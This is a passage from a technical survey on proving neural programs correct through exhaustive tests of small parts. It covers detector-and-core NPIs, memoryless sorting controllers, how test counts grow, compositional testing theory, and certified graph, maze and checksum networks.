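Cai and colleagues needed only one test input for their altered bubble sort, compared with 123 here, but their input covers far more steps. It is an array of ten elements, and sorting it takes about 90 comparisons, each with several steps before and after it. A test input for a detector is a single observation, such as "5 and 2". The 2,078 inputs could also be reduced a great deal if the tester packed many step sequences into each array.

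The two certificates also cover different parts. Cai and colleagues' single array tests only the controller, so it is comparable to the 11 traces that check the CNPI's core. If they had used a trained network to compare the digits, they would have needed roughly another hundred tests, bringing their total close to the CNPI's.

Most of the drop from 2,078 therefore seems to come from giving the controller yes-or-no answers instead of numbers, as Cai and colleagues had already done. With detectors, the comparisons can be learned too and still checked with few tests, but the certificate covers fewer inputs. A detector that has passed tests on the digits 0 to 9 is certified only for those digits, whereas Cai and colleagues' certificate covers any items that can be put in order.

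### Certificates that survive new tasks

The combinators have a clearer advantage when the network has to learn more than one task. A certificate holds for only one set of weights. If learning a new task changes a recursive NPI's weights, its old programs are no longer guaranteed to work, so the tester has to check them all again.

Xiao and colleagues measured this effect by training a recursive NPI on one set of programs, fixing its controller's weights, and training it on a second set. They then retested it on the first set. They did the same with a CNPI and 57 combinators, training it on a random half first and then on the rest. The 57 are all the combinators that have four callable arguments, branch only at the start, and call themselves only at the end.

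| Model | Programs in each set | Accuracy on the new set | Accuracy on the old set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive NPI | Half of all possible programs | Over 90% | 12.9% |
| Recursive NPI | Half of all possible programs | Over 97% | 3.3% |
| Recursive NPI | All possible programs | Over 90% | 6.5% |
| Recursive NPI | All possible programs | Over 97% | 1.7% |
| CNPI | Half of the 57 combinators | 97.7% | 100% |

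The recursive NPI forgot almost everything, even though its controller stayed the same, because training changed the keys that the controller uses to call programs. Xiao and colleagues found that the recursive NPI could learn the new programs only if the keys could also change, and changing them redirected the calls in the old programs. It forgot more when more of the new programs had the same pattern as old ones, such as a loop over different actions.

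In a CNPI the core chooses a blank, so the core doesn't depend on any program's key. Adding a task means adding appliers and perhaps some detectors, while the core and the existing keys and appliers stay the same. New keys can't change the results of old lookups as long as they also have length 1 and differ from the old keys. The proof of Theorem 1 therefore still applies to every old program, and the tester only has to check the new detectors.

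This experiment was a harder test than the theorem requires, because the CNPI had to learn new combinators with a fixed core. In normal use the four combinators are enough, so the core never has to learn another. The CNPI reached only 97.7% on the new combinators, so as a set they would not have passed a check.

Another, simpler way to keep a certificate for a recursive NPI is to save a copy of the network for each task. The copies would take more storage and could not share what they had learned, but each would keep its certificate. So certificates for recursive NPIs don't have to become invalid, although the experiment shows that a single recursive NPI is poorly suited to accumulating certified programs.

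### Parts trained from rewards

A certificate does not depend on how the network was trained, so a tester could apply the same checks to parts that learned without execution traces. Xiao and colleagues tried training without traces by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for completing a task. With a carefully ordered series of exercises, 91 of 100 runs learned the three simplest combinators. With the exercises sampled uniformly instead, only 7 did. A comparable recursive NPI, which had to learn two versions of each program, never succeeded in 100 runs.

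The fully learned sorter was less reliable. In 79 of 100 runs, the CNPI learned an applier for the repeated step in finding the largest element of an array. Some of these appliers worked like a pass of bubble sort and others like selection sort, which looks for the largest element without moving the others along. Both are correct, but a tester who compared traces with those of bubble sort would reject the selection sort. Learned appliers are easy to inspect because the parser turns each one into a list of named programs, which the tester can read to prove the algorithm correct directly.

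*Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* later trained recursive NPIs from rewards by adding a search that tries out possible actions in advance. It kept an ordinary encoder rather than adopting one-bit detectors. When the search also ran during testing, the recursive bubble sort was correct on all 40 random lists at each length up to 100. Without the search, the network sorted 70% of the lists of length 10 and 10% of the lists of length 100. These failures show that recursion doesn't guarantee a correct program, even though it makes the program possible to check. A certificate for the version that uses the search would have to cover both the search and the network.

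### A controller with no memory

Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020) narrowed the interface further in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*. Their sorting controller receives only the results of comparisons between the positions of four pointers and between the elements at or next to them. It has no memory, so its choice at each step depends only on that step's input.

The network was trained to imitate a hand-written algorithm on lists of 10 to 20 elements. It then sorted all 100 random lists at every size tested, up to 1,000 elements. An earlier version, which received the comparisons between every pair of elements, sorted none of the lists of 40 or more. These results are strong evidence for the narrow interface, but they don't prove that the network sorts every list correctly. By the Rule of Three, 100 correct answers at one size support only an error rate below about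 3% at that size.

A certificate may be feasible, though, because a controller without memory is a table with one action for each possible input. Li and colleagues estimate that there are 28^(3.48 × 10^10) such controllers. Their instruction set has 28 actions, so the exponent implies about 35 billion possible inputs. At a million inputs per second, a tester could compare the controller with the hand-written algorithm on all of them in about ten hours. If the two always agreed and the hand-written algorithm were correct, the controller would be correct on lists of every length.

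This comparison works only when the controller imitates a known algorithm. Li and colleagues then trained their controllers with rewards for using fewer steps, and some of the resulting programs were faster than the algorithms they started from. Such a program must differ from the original algorithm on some inputs, so the original's actions no longer show which choices are right. The tester would first have to work out what the new algorithm is and prove that it sorts.

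## How does the number of tests grow with the number of parts?

The sorting controller of Li and colleagues receives only the results of comparisons, but those results can combine in about 35 billion ways. The possibilities for each observation multiply whenever one network receives several observations together. If each observation goes to its own detector, a tester can check the detectors one at a time, and the total number of tests is the sum of the tests for each detector.

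### Products and sums

Suppose a controller without memory receives k observations at once, and the i-th observation can take nᵢ different values. The number of possible inputs is

n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ.

As with the column table for addition, every input that can occur needs its own test if the tester knows nothing about how the controller combines the observations.

Now suppose that each observation goes to a separate detector, which has no memory and outputs one bit, and that a core receives only these bits. The i-th detector needs nᵢ tests, so the total is

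n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ + C,

where C is the number of cases for the core. If every detector gives the right bit for each of its observations, and the core chooses the right action for each combination of bits, the action is right for every combination of observations.

For example, comparing two digits involves 100 possible observations, and checking whether a pointer has reached the end of an array involves 11. A single controller that receives one comparison and three end checks has 100 × 11 × 11 × 11 = 133,100 possible inputs. Testing four separate detectors takes only 100 + 11 + 11 + 11 = 133 tests. Testing a core that receives the detectors' four output bits takes another 2⁴ = 16, for a total of 149.

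The figure of 133,100 is right only if the observations vary independently, and they often don't. In bubble sort, the comparison and one of the end checks use the same array element, so many combinations are impossible. A tester may leave out a combination after proving that it can't occur. With separate detectors, the tester can usually skip that proof, because testing the impossible cases as well adds little work.

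Separate detectors reduce the number of tests only if they discard detail. Four yes-or-no observations have 16 combinations, so the core needs 16 tests. Giving each observation its own detector would add eight tests and leave the core's 16 unchanged. Discarding detail also limits what the core can do. If an algorithm depends on whether two digits differ by more than 3, it needs another detector for that condition.

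Each new detector also doubles the number of bit combinations, which matters if the core receives all the bits at once. The table shows the growth for detectors with 11 possible observations each.

| Detectors | Combinations of observations | Detector tests | Core tests, all bits at once | Core tests, bits combined in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14,641 | 44 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 26 billion | 110 | 1,024 | 36 |
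| 20 | 6.7 × 10^20 | 220 | 1,048,576 | 76 |
| 40 | 4.5 × 10^41 | 440 | 1.1 trillion | 156 |

In the last column, the core consists of k − 1 small parts that each turn two bits into one, so each part has four cases. That many parts are enough for a rule such as "every condition holds", but many rules on k bits need far more. The total stays small only if no single part receives many bits at once. The core that Xiao and colleagues designed receives one bit at a time, so its number of cases doesn't depend on the number of detectors.

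Chip engineers have long used the same arithmetic. *Exhaustive and Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing* (McCluskey, 1987) describes how to test each segment of a circuit, or each output, on every combination of the inputs that affect it. One example is a chip with two switches, each of which passes on one of its own four data inputs, selected by two control inputs that the switches share. The chip has ten inputs and therefore 1,024 possible patterns. But each output depends on only six inputs, so 64 patterns test that output completely, and the same 64 can test both outputs if both switches receive the same data.

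This saving depends on the tester knowing which inputs affect which output. If a manufacturing fault connected the second switch to one of the first switch's data inputs, the chip would still pass all 64 shared tests, because the two data inputs always have the same value in those tests.

### Steps and resets

A part with memory can receive up to n^t different sequences of observations, where n is the number of possible observations per step and t is the number of steps between resets. A tester who checks the output after every step also covers the shorter sequences, since each is the beginning of a longer one.

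The controller with 133,100 possible inputs would have about 2.4 × 10^15 three-step input sequences. With separate detectors, the total rises only to 141 tests. The detectors have no memory, so they still need 133, and a core that receives one bit per step needs 2³ = 8, one for each sequence.

A reset splits a run into shorter stretches of time, much as detectors split an observation into parts. With ten possible observations at each step, six steps without a reset allow a million sequences. If a reset clears the memory after the third step, each half allows only 1,000 sequences, so 2,000 tests are enough for both.

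If the second half needs information from the first, the first half has to write it into the environment, where it becomes an extra observation for the second half. If this information can take v values, the second half has 1,000v cases. A single carry bit (v = 2) raises the total from 2,000 to 3,000. If the first half passed on all three of its observations, v would be 1,000 and the total would be slightly more than the original million. A reset therefore saves the most tests when later steps need little information from earlier ones.

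If t has no limit, no finite set of tests covers every sequence, so the tester needs to know something else about the part, such as a limit on its number of states.

### Many cases in one run

These totals count cases, and one run can contain many of them. Suppose a program goes through a list and counts how often an element is larger than the next one. Its comparison detector has to handle every ordered pair of symbols. If the only symbols are 0, 1 and 2, the list

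0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 0

contains all nine pairs as neighbours. For the ten digits, a list of 101 elements can contain all 100 pairs, and no shorter list can, because a list of L elements has only L − 1 pairs of neighbours. Mathematicians call such arrangements *de Bruijn sequences*. They also exist for longer groups. A list of 1,002 digits, for example, can contain every group of three.

The tester has to check the detector's answer at every step of such a run, because a wrong "yes" for one pair and a wrong "no" for another would cancel out in the final count. Long runs are also less useful for finding several errors at once. In a program that changes its environment, one wrong action can alter the rest of the run, which may then no longer contain the cases the tester planned.

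Constructing a compact run can be difficult. Random problems, which Cai and colleagues used for most of their tasks, repeat many cases before the last few missing ones appear. If 100 pairs are equally likely, a tester has to draw about 519 on average to get them all. For the 65,536 pairs of bytes, the average is about 765,000.

### Larger alphabets

A detector that compares two symbols from an alphabet of b symbols has b² cases to test. That is 100 cases for digits and 65,536 for bytes, which have 256 possible values. For 32-bit numbers it is 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, which would take almost 600 years to check at a billion pairs a second.

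The number becomes small again if the network compares the two numbers digit by digit. Let r be the answer so far to the question "is the first number larger?", starting with "no". The network works from right to left. At each place it receives the digits x and y together with r, and produces a new answer r′:

- if x > y, then r′ is "yes";
- if x < y, then r′ is "no";
- if x = y, then r′ is the same as r.

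After k places, r is the correct answer for the numbers formed by the last k digits. This is true at the start, when both numbers are 0. At each further place, if the new digits differ, they decide the comparison because they outweigh everything to their right. If they are equal, r stays the same. By induction, the final answer is correct for numbers of any length. For decimal digits, the tester has to check 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, as many as for a column of addition.

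Reading fewer bits at a time makes the check smaller but the run longer:

| Bits read at a time | Steps for 32-bit numbers | Cases to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 512 |
| 8 | 4 | 131,072 |
| 16 | 2 | 8.6 billion |
| 32 | 1 | 1.8 × 10^19 |

The eight cases in the first row do not test the starting value of r. If r starts as "yes", a network with the same eight responses computes "greater or equal" instead of "greater". Testing the network on one pair of equal numbers shows which rule it follows.

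The method works for addition because only one bit, the carry, has to pass from each place to the next. If a network multiplies by adding up all the digit products in each column, the carry can grow with the length of the numbers, so no table of fixed size covers every column. If it instead writes out the multiplication as a series of additions on a scratch pad, it needs only small steps. For some questions, such as whether an image shows a 7, nobody knows how to split the task into small steps, so the tester is left with a part that has too many inputs to test.

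The network must also actually work digit by digit. A trained detector that takes in two whole 32-bit numbers needs just as many tests even if a simpler method exists.

### Detectors that several programs share

When programs share detectors, the number of tests depends on how many different conditions the programs check, not on how many programs there are. Xiao and colleagues used rewards to train their network to sort, and in their exercises six programs check whether the pointer P2 is still inside the array. With an alphabet of 11 symbols, testing that detector once takes 11 tests, while testing it separately for each program would take 66.

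Sharing can also reduce the number of tests within one program. The three end detectors in the earlier example perform the same check on different pointers. If ordinary code gave a single detector the symbol under the relevant pointer, the total for the detectors would fall from 133 to 111. But the certificate would then depend on this code always selecting the right pointer. A designer can nearly always reduce the number of tests by moving work into the trusted part, so comparing two designs by their test counts makes sense only if both rely on the same assumptions.

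### When correct parts make a correct system

Adding up the tests of the parts is valid only under three conditions. Each part must depend only on things its tests covered. Each part must have been tested on every input it receives from another part. And someone must prove that the parts, connected as they are, solve the task.

A design can break the first condition by accident. If two detectors share a layer that receives both observations, either detector's answer may depend on both, and the tester has to go back to trying every combination. McCluskey gives an example from hardware, a switch with inputs X, A and B that should output B when X is 0 and A when X is 1. Suppose a short circuit mixes the output back into the input, so that when X is 1, the chip outputs A only if its previous output was 1, and otherwise outputs 0. This faulty chip can pass all eight input patterns if they are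 tested in an unlucky order, such as 000, 010, 001, 011, 111, 110, 100, 101 (with each pattern written as XAB). But if 110 comes directly after 010, the chip outputs 0 instead of 1. The fault has given the chip a memory, so testing each pattern by itself is no longer enough.

The second condition can fail for a network that adds three numbers column by column. A tester used to adding two numbers might check every combination of three digits with an incoming carry of 0 or 1, which makes 2,000 cases. A network that treats any carry above 0 as 1 would pass all of them. In 99 + 99 + 99, however, the units add up to 27, so the network writes 7 and carries 2. In the tens column it should write 9, because 27 + 2 is 29, but it counts the carry as 1 and writes 8. It then writes the last carry in front and gets 287 instead of 297. The tests missed this error because they did not include a carry of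 2, which the columns can produce.

Testing an incoming carry of 2 as well raises the number of cases to 3,000 and solves the problem. Three digits and a carry of 2 add up to at most 29, so no column produces a carry above 2. A few random sums would also have exposed the mistake, because at least 12% of random columns produce a carry of 2. Tests of the whole system can't replace the proof, but they are still worth running because they quickly reveal many errors in how the parts fit together.

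The digit-by-digit comparison shows how the third condition can fail. If a network passes all 200 cases but reads the numbers from left to right, it outputs "no" when asked whether 21 is larger than 12. Its answer is "yes" after it compares 2 with 1, then changes to "no" after it compares 1 with 2. Both steps follow the rule, but the rule only works when the digits are read from right to left.

Software engineers face the same problem when they combine separately tested components. *Compositional Specifications for ioco Testing* (2019) examines when tests of the components can replace tests of the complete system. *Compositionality in Model-Based Testing* (van Cuyck, van Arragon and Tretmans, 2023) shows that they can't always do so, using a simple parking system for a car. A sensor reports whether there is an obstacle, and a parking unit steers the car until the sensor reports one. Each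 component meets its specification. But if the sensor first reports that the way is clear and then detects an obstacle, such as a person walking behind the car, the parking unit may ignore the second report and continue. Its specification doesn't define a response to a warning at that point, so tests of the unit alone would never reveal the problem.

The researchers propose a condition called *mutual acceptance*, which requires a component's specification to define what happens next whenever another component can send it a signal. They prove that if two specifications meet this condition and each component conforms to its own specification, the combined system conforms to the combined specification. Checking the condition means covering every pair of states that the two specifications can reach together, which can be as many as the product of their numbers of states. But a computer can do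 this on the specifications without running the components. The check is unnecessary if the receiving component has a defined response to every signal at all times, as a core does if the tester has checked it on both bits at every step.

A part can also fail its own tests without harming the system. In McCluskey's switch, two gates feed a third, and the two never both output 1 at once. The third gate should output 1 when at least one input is 1. If it is faulty and outputs 0 when both are 1, the switch still works, because that case never occurs. If the three conditions hold, passing every part's tests is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the system to be correct.

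### Parts that depend on each other

A tester could leave the impossible case out of the third gate's tests if the other two gates have passed theirs. Researchers call this *assume-guarantee reasoning* and have used it to verify software and hardware since the 1980s. They prove that one part works correctly if its surroundings satisfy some assumption, and then prove that the other parts always satisfy it.

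This reasoning can fail when each part relies on the other. For example, two parts might each output whatever the other outputs. Each part then always outputs 0 if its input is always 0, but it doesn't follow that both always output 0, since both could output 1 forever. The conclusion does follow if both start at 0 and each copies what the other output one step earlier, because neither can then be the first to output a 1.

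A network made of detectors and a core has a similar circular dependency. The core chooses the right action only if the detectors give it the right bits. The detectors are guaranteed to do so only if the environment contains only tested symbols, meaning those on which the tester checked the detectors. But the environment's contents depend on the core's earlier actions. Induction over the steps of the run resolves this. The environment starts with a valid input. If it contains only tested symbols at some step, the detectors give the right bits and the core chooses the right action. If the correct program never writes an untested symbol, the environment also contains only tested symbols at the next step. In the faulty three-number adder, this induction fails as soon as a column writes a carry of 2.

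### Assumptions in ordinary software testing

Researchers were looking for tests that prove ordinary programs correct long before neural programs existed. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, calls a set of tests *reliable* for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. Every program has a reliable set, because one input on which it fails is enough if the program is incorrect, and any set will do if it is correct. But choosing the set this way requires knowing whether the program is correct, and Howden proved that no effective strategy produces reliable tests for all programs.

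One response is to consider fewer programs. Chow tests only the control structure of software that a finite-state machine can model, citing the fact that the general problem is unsolvable. Similarly, a certificate only has to work for the functions in the hypothesis class.

Another response is to state what the tests assume. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008) describe two common assumptions in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*. A *uniformity hypothesis* is the assumption that if a program handles one case in a group correctly, it handles them all correctly. A *regularity hypothesis* is the assumption that if a program passes every test up to some size, it passes all larger ones.

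Their main example is a program that stores a collection of numbers and can look up or remove one of them. Six rules define its correct behaviour. One, for instance, is that looking up a number in an empty collection gives "no". If the program treats all the cases under a rule alike, six tests are enough. Gaudel and Le Gall warn that this assumption is often too strong and suggest dividing the rules into narrower cases. For example, the rule for looking past a stored number that doesn't match has three cases, because the rest of the collection may be empty, begin with the wanted number, or begin with another one. In practice, test engineers have usually been satisfied with dividing the rules once or twice, but this leaves the assumption unproved.

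Some of these hypotheses can be proved for a network divided into detectors and a core. The core receives the same bit for "5 and 2" as for "9 and 4", so it must treat the two pairs alike. If the core is reset after a limited number of steps, regularity can also be proved, because a core that responds correctly to every sequence up to that limit never receives a longer one that it could get wrong. Both proofs require that the core has no hidden memory that survives the reset, and Gaudel and Le Gall list having no hidden internal state among the basic conditions for testing any program. Neither proof applies inside a learned comparison detector, so the tester has to check all 100 pairs.

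## Do local checks work for other kinds of network?

The networks certified so far carry out one step at a time and clear their memory at each call. Many other networks have no call stack and apply one small rule at every position of the input at once, repeating it for many rounds. If the rule receives only a few values, each from a finite set, a tester can check it on every possible combination. Induction over the rounds then extends the result to inputs of every size.

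Local checks can work for networks that compute the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid of cells that are on or off. A cell's next value depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours, so there are 2^9 = 512 possible neighbourhoods. If a network gives the right value for all 512 and uses the same weights at every cell, it computes the next generation correctly on a board of any size. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) certified two Game of Life networks this way for boards whose edges wrap around.

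### One rule for shortest paths

*Spec2Weights* constructs networks without training them. For each task, a language model of the Claude Opus family received a plain-language description and a fixed architecture, and wrote a short program that sets every weight. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved 12 of the 15 networks in the main suite exact on a stated set of inputs.

One of the 12 finds shortest paths. Its input is a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges, where each edge has a whole-number length from 1 to 5. The network has to find the distance from one node, the source, to every other node. It is a *graph neural network*, in which each node stores some numbers and updates them every round using messages from its neighbours. All nodes use the same update rule.

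Here each node v stores a closeness c(v) between 0 and a fixed limit B. The source starts at B and every other node at 0. In each round, a neighbour u sends its own closeness minus the length w(u, v) of the connecting edge, and the node keeps only the largest message:

m(v) = max over neighbours u of (c(u) − w(u, v)).

The network then computes the new closeness F(c, m) from the old closeness c and the message m. The correct rule is to take the larger of the two. Suppose B is 4,096, the source has an edge of length 2 to node x and one of length 5 to node y, and an edge of length 1 joins x and y. After one round, x has closeness 4,094 and y has 4,091. In the second round, x sends y the value 4,093, which replaces 4,091. The distance from the source to y is therefore 4,096 − 4,093 = 3, through x.

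Theorem 2 of *Spec2Weights* states that a finite check of F is enough. If F(c, m) = max(c, m) for every whole number c from 0 to B and every whole number m from −5 to B, then on every graph, after t rounds,

c(v) = max(0, B − d(v)),

where d(v) is the length of the shortest route from the source to v that uses at most t edges.

The proof is by induction on the rounds. Before the first round only the source has a route, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds after t rounds. A neighbour u with a route of length d(u) sends B − (d(u) + w), or a negative number if d(u) + w is more than B, so the largest useful message comes from the neighbour that offers the shortest route. Taking the larger of this message and the old closeness keeps the shorter route. A neighbour without a route sends a negative number, which changes nothing. All messages stay between −5 and B, so the tester has checked every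 pair that F receives. A shortest route never visits a node twice, so in a graph with n nodes it has at most n − 1 edges. After n − 1 rounds, B − c(v) is therefore the true distance, if that distance is at most B, which is 4,096 in the written network.

The check covered about 17 million pairs (4,097 × 4,102) and took two seconds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also had to prove that the update depends only on c and m, because an unexpected connection among the network's 177 weights could make it treat the same pair differently at different nodes. Only 11 weights are non-zero, and inspection showed that the two numbers each node uses affect the update only through their sum, c.

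The number of neighbours does not matter because fixed code passes on only the largest message. If the code summed the messages instead, m could grow with the number of neighbours, and no finite table of pairs would cover every graph.

### Mazes, genes and card numbers

The maze network computes the distance from every cell of a grid to a goal. Each cell stores one bit recording whether the search has reached it. In each round, a free cell's bit should become 1 if the cell is the goal, if its bit is already 1, or if any of its four neighbours has a 1. The cell's distance is the number of rounds its bit spends at 0. A free cell has 2^6 = 64 configurations, since it may or may not be the goal, and its own bit and its four neighbours' bits can each be 0 or 1. A wall is never the goal and its own bit is always 0, so only its neighbours' bits vary, which adds 2^4 = 16. The network passed all 80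 cases and is therefore correct on grids of every size, as long as it runs for at least as many rounds as the largest distance.

The gene finder reads DNA in groups of three letters, called *codons*, of which there are 64. Inside a gene, it has to name the amino acid that each codon stands for, and elsewhere it has to report that there is no gene. It is a recurrent network whose memory is never cleared. As with other recurrent networks, tests of its answers alone can't certify it, but a tester who can read its memory can find which states actually occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied all 64 codons to the empty memory, then to each new state that appeared, until they found no more. There were three states, which makes 3 × 64 = 192 transitions. All were right, so the network is exact on DNA of any length, if the first codon starts at the first letter.

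Cai and colleagues built their set of step sequences by a similar search, but they followed the correct program and had to work out by hand what the environment could contain. Here the search runs on the network itself, and any codon can follow any other, so a computer can do the whole search.

The card checksum always takes 16 digits, so the difficulty is the number of possible inputs, 10^16. The rule doubles every second digit, adds together the two digits of any result above 9, and accepts the number if the total of all 16 values is divisible by 10. The network has no memory and receives all 16 digits at once. To check it, the tester goes through the positions in order, listing the distinct combinations of the sums inside the hidden units and the correct remainder so far. If two partial card numbers give the same combination, adding the same digits to both will lead to the same network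 output and the same correct answer, so the tester keeps only one. After the last digit, 145 combinations remain, which matches the number of possible totals, 0 to 144. Checking the network's answer for each combination covers all 10^16 numbers and took a tenth of a second. Testing the numbers individually at a billion a second would take almost four months.

| Network | Cases checked | What the proof covers |
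|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | 512 neighbourhoods | Boards of every size |
| Maze distance | 80 cell configurations | Grids of every size |
| Shortest paths | 1.7 × 10^7 pairs | Every graph, up to a known distance |
| Gene finder | 192 transitions | DNA of every length |
| Card checksum | 145 final states | All 10^16 card numbers |

### Why written weights are easy to check

These checks take little computation because a language model wrote the weights. The weights are mostly small whole numbers or short binary fractions, and few of them are active, so the networks reach few different states. In the checksum network, every hidden unit depends on the same total. If training had produced long decimal weights, two card numbers with the same total would usually give slightly different sums in the hidden units. The tester could not merge them into one state, and the list of states could grow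 up to tenfold with each digit.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that verifying neural networks is hard in general, even when every weight is −1, 0 or 1. So besides simple weights, local checks depend on each network having a structure that the tester can recognise and use.

Written weights can be wrong too. The language model that wrote the day-of-week network entered one constant as 4 instead of 5, which put every answer off by a day until the researchers corrected it. The researchers also had fresh sessions of the model write networks for 30 new tasks, and certified 25 of the first submissions as exact. The other five computed income tax and were off by up to 11 cents.

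Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that an ordinary program is simpler than a network for a rule used on its own. A certified written network is useful mainly when the rule has to be implemented as a network, such as when it is part of a larger model that also contains learned parts.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained the same architectures on examples. The network trained to recognise valid Sudoku grids made no errors in any test, but the one trained on card numbers was still at chance after ten million examples. A maze network four times as wide as the written one got about 99% of cells right on 10 × 10 grids, the largest size used in training, but at most 0.15% on 30 × 30 grids. A network that had learned the 80-case rule would have been right on both. They attribute this failure to errors that accumulate over the rounds, but have not proved it.

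### Altered networks that random tests miss

The certificates also make it possible to measure how well random testing finds small faults. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made 200 copies of each of four written networks and changed one weight in each copy, setting it to zero, reversing its sign, or moving it up or down by 1. They used the certificates to check whether each copy was still exact, and 567 of the 800 were not. They then ran each faulty copy on 20,000 random inputs.

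| Network | Faulty copies | Missed by 20,000 random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 186 | 0 |
| Day of the week | 172 | 1 |
| Internet address routing | 158 | 29 |
| Card checksum | 51 | 12 |
| Total | 567 | 42 |

Random testing missed 7.4% of the faulty copies overall, but the rate varied widely between tasks. In the routing network, some hidden units handle only a narrow range of addresses, so a fault in one of them rarely shows up in a random test. Random testing probably misses checksum faults for a similar reason. A random card number usually has a total near 72, and totals of 10 or 140 are so rare that a sample of 20,000 numbers will almost certainly contain neither. A weight that matters only for those totals can be wrong without affecting the test result.

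By the Rule of Three, 20,000 tests without an error support an error rate below 0.015%. The 42 copies are consistent with that bound, but they are not exact. The 7.4% figure applies to single random changes in these four networks.

### Trained networks with discrete states

Training usually produces a network whose stored numbers can take any value, so there is no finite table to check. In *neural algorithmic reasoning*, researchers train graph neural networks to imitate known algorithms, typically with *hints*, which are records of the algorithm's state after every step. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) warns that even hints do not guarantee that the network's internal numbers will follow the algorithm. A correctly sorted output doesn't show that they do, because every correct sorting method gives the same output.

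Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, removed this freedom by changing the architecture in three ways.

- After every step, the network replaces the numbers stored at each node and edge with one of a few fixed states.
- Each node receives a message from only one neighbour, the one with the highest attention score. Ordinary attention mixes the messages of all neighbours, and the mixture changes as the graph grows.
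- Edge lengths and other numbers stay outside the states. They can only decide between neighbours that are otherwise equally important. The network can choose to add, move or increase these numbers, but ordinary code does the arithmetic.

A node's next state then depends only on its current state and the one message it receives, which itself depends on discrete states. With k node states and one attention head, a node's update has at most k² cases, or four when k is 2. The table of cases for edges is similarly short. The tester runs the trained network on each case and compares the result with the algorithm's transition.

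The tester must also check that each node selects the right neighbour. Each neighbour's score depends only on discrete states and one extra bit, which indicates whether that neighbour has the best number, such as the shortest edge. The scores can therefore take only a few values. If these are in the right order, the node selects correctly however many neighbours it has.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained such networks on six graph algorithms, including breadth-first search and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, using graphs of at most 16 nodes. The networks made no errors on test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. The table compares them with an earlier design, the Pointer Graph Network, on breadth-first search.

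| Nodes in the graph | Earlier design, nodes correct | Earlier design, whole graphs correct | Discrete design, whole graphs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 100% |
| 160 | 99.6% | 66.3% | 100% |
| 800 | 98.7% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 1,600 | 98.5% | 0% | 100% |

The researchers then checked the state transitions and attention scores of their trained networks by hand, and concluded that the networks follow the algorithms on graphs of any size. This shows that a tester can certify a network that has no call stack, even if its weights come from training. As with the detectors and the core, the certificate relies on a trusted part. In these experiments, the code that does the arithmetic was fixed, and the number of steps was set from outside to match the correct algorithm's run, so the networks did not determine when to stop.

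### What happens without hints

The discrete networks learned from hints for every step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried to train one on breadth-first search using only final answers, varying the size of the training graphs and the number of states, but never got a perfect score. Their best networks with k node states tended to use them to number the layers of nodes around the starting point. These networks worked for about k layers and failed further out. The false three-digit adder of Papazov and colleagues fails in the same way.

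Extra states make this kind of counting possible. Breadth-first search needs only two node states and two edge states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that if a network with no more states than this is correct on a sufficiently varied set of test graphs, it must be correct on graphs of every size. They therefore recommend looking for perfect scores with as few states as possible. This matches the earlier result that a parity machine that fails only on long inputs must have many states.

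More recently, *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) also gave a proof about a network trained without hints, from yes-or-no answers alone. In earlier work, the same researchers proved that a language model does arithmetic correctly on numbers of any length. Each step depends only on a limited view, and there are finitely many views, so they could check them all. They also describe a recurrent adder that others proved correct for every length, using the proof language Lean. That adder learned from the correct carry after every step, and there was no such proof for a version that received the carry only after the last step.

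### Exact learning from a few instructions

All these certificates apply to a network that has already been trained. Another approach is to prove before training that a suitable set of examples will produce a network that computes the algorithm exactly. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) did this for binary arithmetic, using single instructions as training examples instead of complete sums.

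The addition method repeats two kinds of step. In each column, it replaces the upper bit with 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1, and writes a carry if both are. It then moves each carry into the lower row of the next column. This takes four instructions per column: one for each of the bit pairs 01, 10 and 11, and one for the carry. Learning to add two 10-bit numbers therefore takes 40 training examples, although there are about a million (4^10) such pairs. Multiplication takes 21 examples per bit.

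The proof concerns networks with one hidden layer in the limit where that layer is infinitely wide. In this limit, a formula gives the average output of the trained network over all random starting weights. Suppose an output bit should be 1. The formula gives

average output = w₁ + u · w₀,

where w₁ is the positive contribution of the one instruction that applies, w₀ is a small contribution, negative or zero, from each instruction that doesn't apply, and u is the number of those that would also set this bit to 1. The average has the right sign if u is less than w₁/|w₀|. For addition, this ratio is at least 4 and u is at most 1. If the bit should be 0, no instruction that applies sets it, so the average is never positive.

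A single trained network can deviate from this average because of its random starting weights. Back de Luca and colleagues therefore train many networks, average their outputs, and round every bit after each step so that small errors cannot accumulate. They prove that with enough networks, the rounded result is right for all inputs of the given length with any probability below 1. The number of networks needed grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The input layer has a fixed size, so adding longer numbers requires retraining.

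*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* largely removes this restriction by using the same trained group of networks at every node. The number of training examples then depends on the number of bits l in each stored value and the largest number of neighbours D, not directly on the number of nodes. This number grows as l · D² for passing a message through a graph and for the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm, and as l · D³ for breadth-first and depth-first search. Message passing works on graphs of any size. The other three algorithms give each node its own number, so with l bits they handle at most 2^l − 1 nodes.

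This guarantee is that training will succeed with high probability. Unlike a certificate, it doesn't show whether a particular group of networks is exact. The number of networks needed also grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that one group will be right on graphs of every size, even for message passing.

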